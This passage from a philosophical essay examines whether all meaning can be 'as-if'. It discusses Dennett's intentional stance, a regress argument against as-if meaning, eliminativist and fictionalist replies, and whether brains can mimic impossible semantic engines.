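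Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that we will eventually have to decide whether a language model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned people's remarks into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about them, yet Congdon feels that it differs from a language model in more than degree. This may simply be because ELIZA did almost nothing with people's answers, so attributing a desire to it helped little in predicting its behavior. But Congdon is right that the word "quasi-belief" doesn't answer Al and Bo's question.

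### Can all meaning be as-if?

If Mike's beliefs get their content from the way Ike interprets him, where does Ike's interpretation get its content? Toon reports that Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa put this question to Dennett. It leads to a general argument against the claim that all meaning is as-if:

1. To treat something as if it had meaning is to have a thought about it.
2. That thought has a meaning.
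3. If all meaning is as-if, the thought has its meaning only because someone treats it as if it had one.
4. That requires another thought, which requires another, and so on without end.
5. Nothing can get a meaning from a series in which every member is still waiting for its own.
6. So if anyone treats anything as if it had meaning, some meaning isn't as-if.

Dennett can accept the conclusion. If beliefs are real patterns, then Ike's thought about Mike depends on a pattern in Ike's behavior that exists even if nobody ever interprets him. Chaitin's test doesn't need a reader either, because the shorter description can be a computer program that prints the data, and whether it does so isn't a matter of opinion. The argument is harder to reconcile with some of Dennett's earlier wording. Stich quotes him as calling beliefs "idealized fictions", and a fiction seems to need someone to make it up.

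An eliminativist would reject the opening premise. Critics told Paul Churchland that he couldn't assert that there are no beliefs unless he believed it. He replied that they were assuming assertions require beliefs, which was the point in dispute. He compared them to someone who thinks living things need a vital spirit and tells a doubter, "If you were right, you'd be dead." His reply is a fair defence of the claim that there are no beliefs, but a weaker defence of the claim that nothing has any meaning, because then the sentence stating that claim would have no meaning either. Anyone who makes that claim has to explain why asserting it is better than denying it, and can't answer that it is true.

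Toon admits that fictionalism is in more danger than eliminativism here, because fictionalists tell people to pretend, and pretending seems to be a state of mind. He replies that pretence is a public activity with rules. For example, an actor in *An Inspector Calls* may be thinking about collecting his children from school, but he is still pretending to be the inspector. That may be true, but a recording of his voice isn't pretending to be anyone, even if a theatre plays it at the right moments. The actor differs from the recording partly because he understands what he is doing, so pretence may require thought.

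Toon's better answer is that the regress stops at public language. Ike's interpretation can consist of words, which have real meaning because of social customs. In saying this, Toon accepts the argument's conclusion that some meaning isn't as-if. He must then explain how words could get their meaning without help from thoughts that already depend on words. Following Haugeland, he suggests that creatures with simple wants and beliefs, like those of animals, might copy one another and punish those who didn't conform, and so develop customs for using tools and then for using sounds.

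Egan needs an answer of this kind too. She can say that a scientist's brain carries out the process of describing a frog whether or not anyone describes the scientist, just as an adder adds when nobody is watching. That explains how the process works, but not what the description means. If "fly" in the scientist's report means *fly* only relative to someone else's gloss, and that gloss has its meaning only relative to another, without end, then nothing makes the frog's state mean *fly* even for the scientist's purposes. The gloss view is safer if it covers only states in the head and leaves the meaning of public words to another theory.

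The argument shows that some meaning isn't as-if, but it doesn't show whose, so it doesn't favour Bo over the box. An engineer could program a third box to predict box B's lights by assuming that box B knows the truth about most things. Someone who thinks that only people treat things as if they had meaning would have to say that the third box is just calculating, while Bo, who predicts the same lights, is having a thought about box B. They would then need to identify a difference between the two, which is what the dispute was about in the first place.

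### Mimicking an impossible machine

Dennett says that brains mimic semantic engines and also that semantic engines are impossible. A comment on the blog post *Reading Dennett* (2014) uses both claims to argue, against Dennett, that there must be more to the world than nature. If brains mimic semantic engines, there must be semantic engines to mimic, and Dennett admits that nothing in nature could be one.

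The claim that only real things can be mimicked is mistaken, since children pretend to be dragons. A closer comparison is a puck on an air table, which slides almost as if there were no friction. No surface is completely frictionless, but we can measure how close this one comes. Toon describes the philosopher Hans Vaihinger's distinction between fictions that are merely false, such as motion without friction, and fictions that make no sense if taken literally, such as an atom that has mass but no size. A semantic engine may be the second kind, because it is hard to say what responding directly to a meaning would be. The idea could still be useful, since physicists have calculated successfully with masses that take up no space.

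But we can say that something comes close to an ideal only if we can measure the distance. For the puck, we can measure how much speed it loses. For a brain or a box, we have to compare its responses with the ones that would be right given the meanings. Box B's red light for Lagos in 1992 counts as a failure only because the sentence means something false. So Dennett still needs meanings, even though he doesn't need semantic engines. Someone who thinks that nothing means anything can't use the comparison with friction, because there would be no right responses for a brain to come close to.
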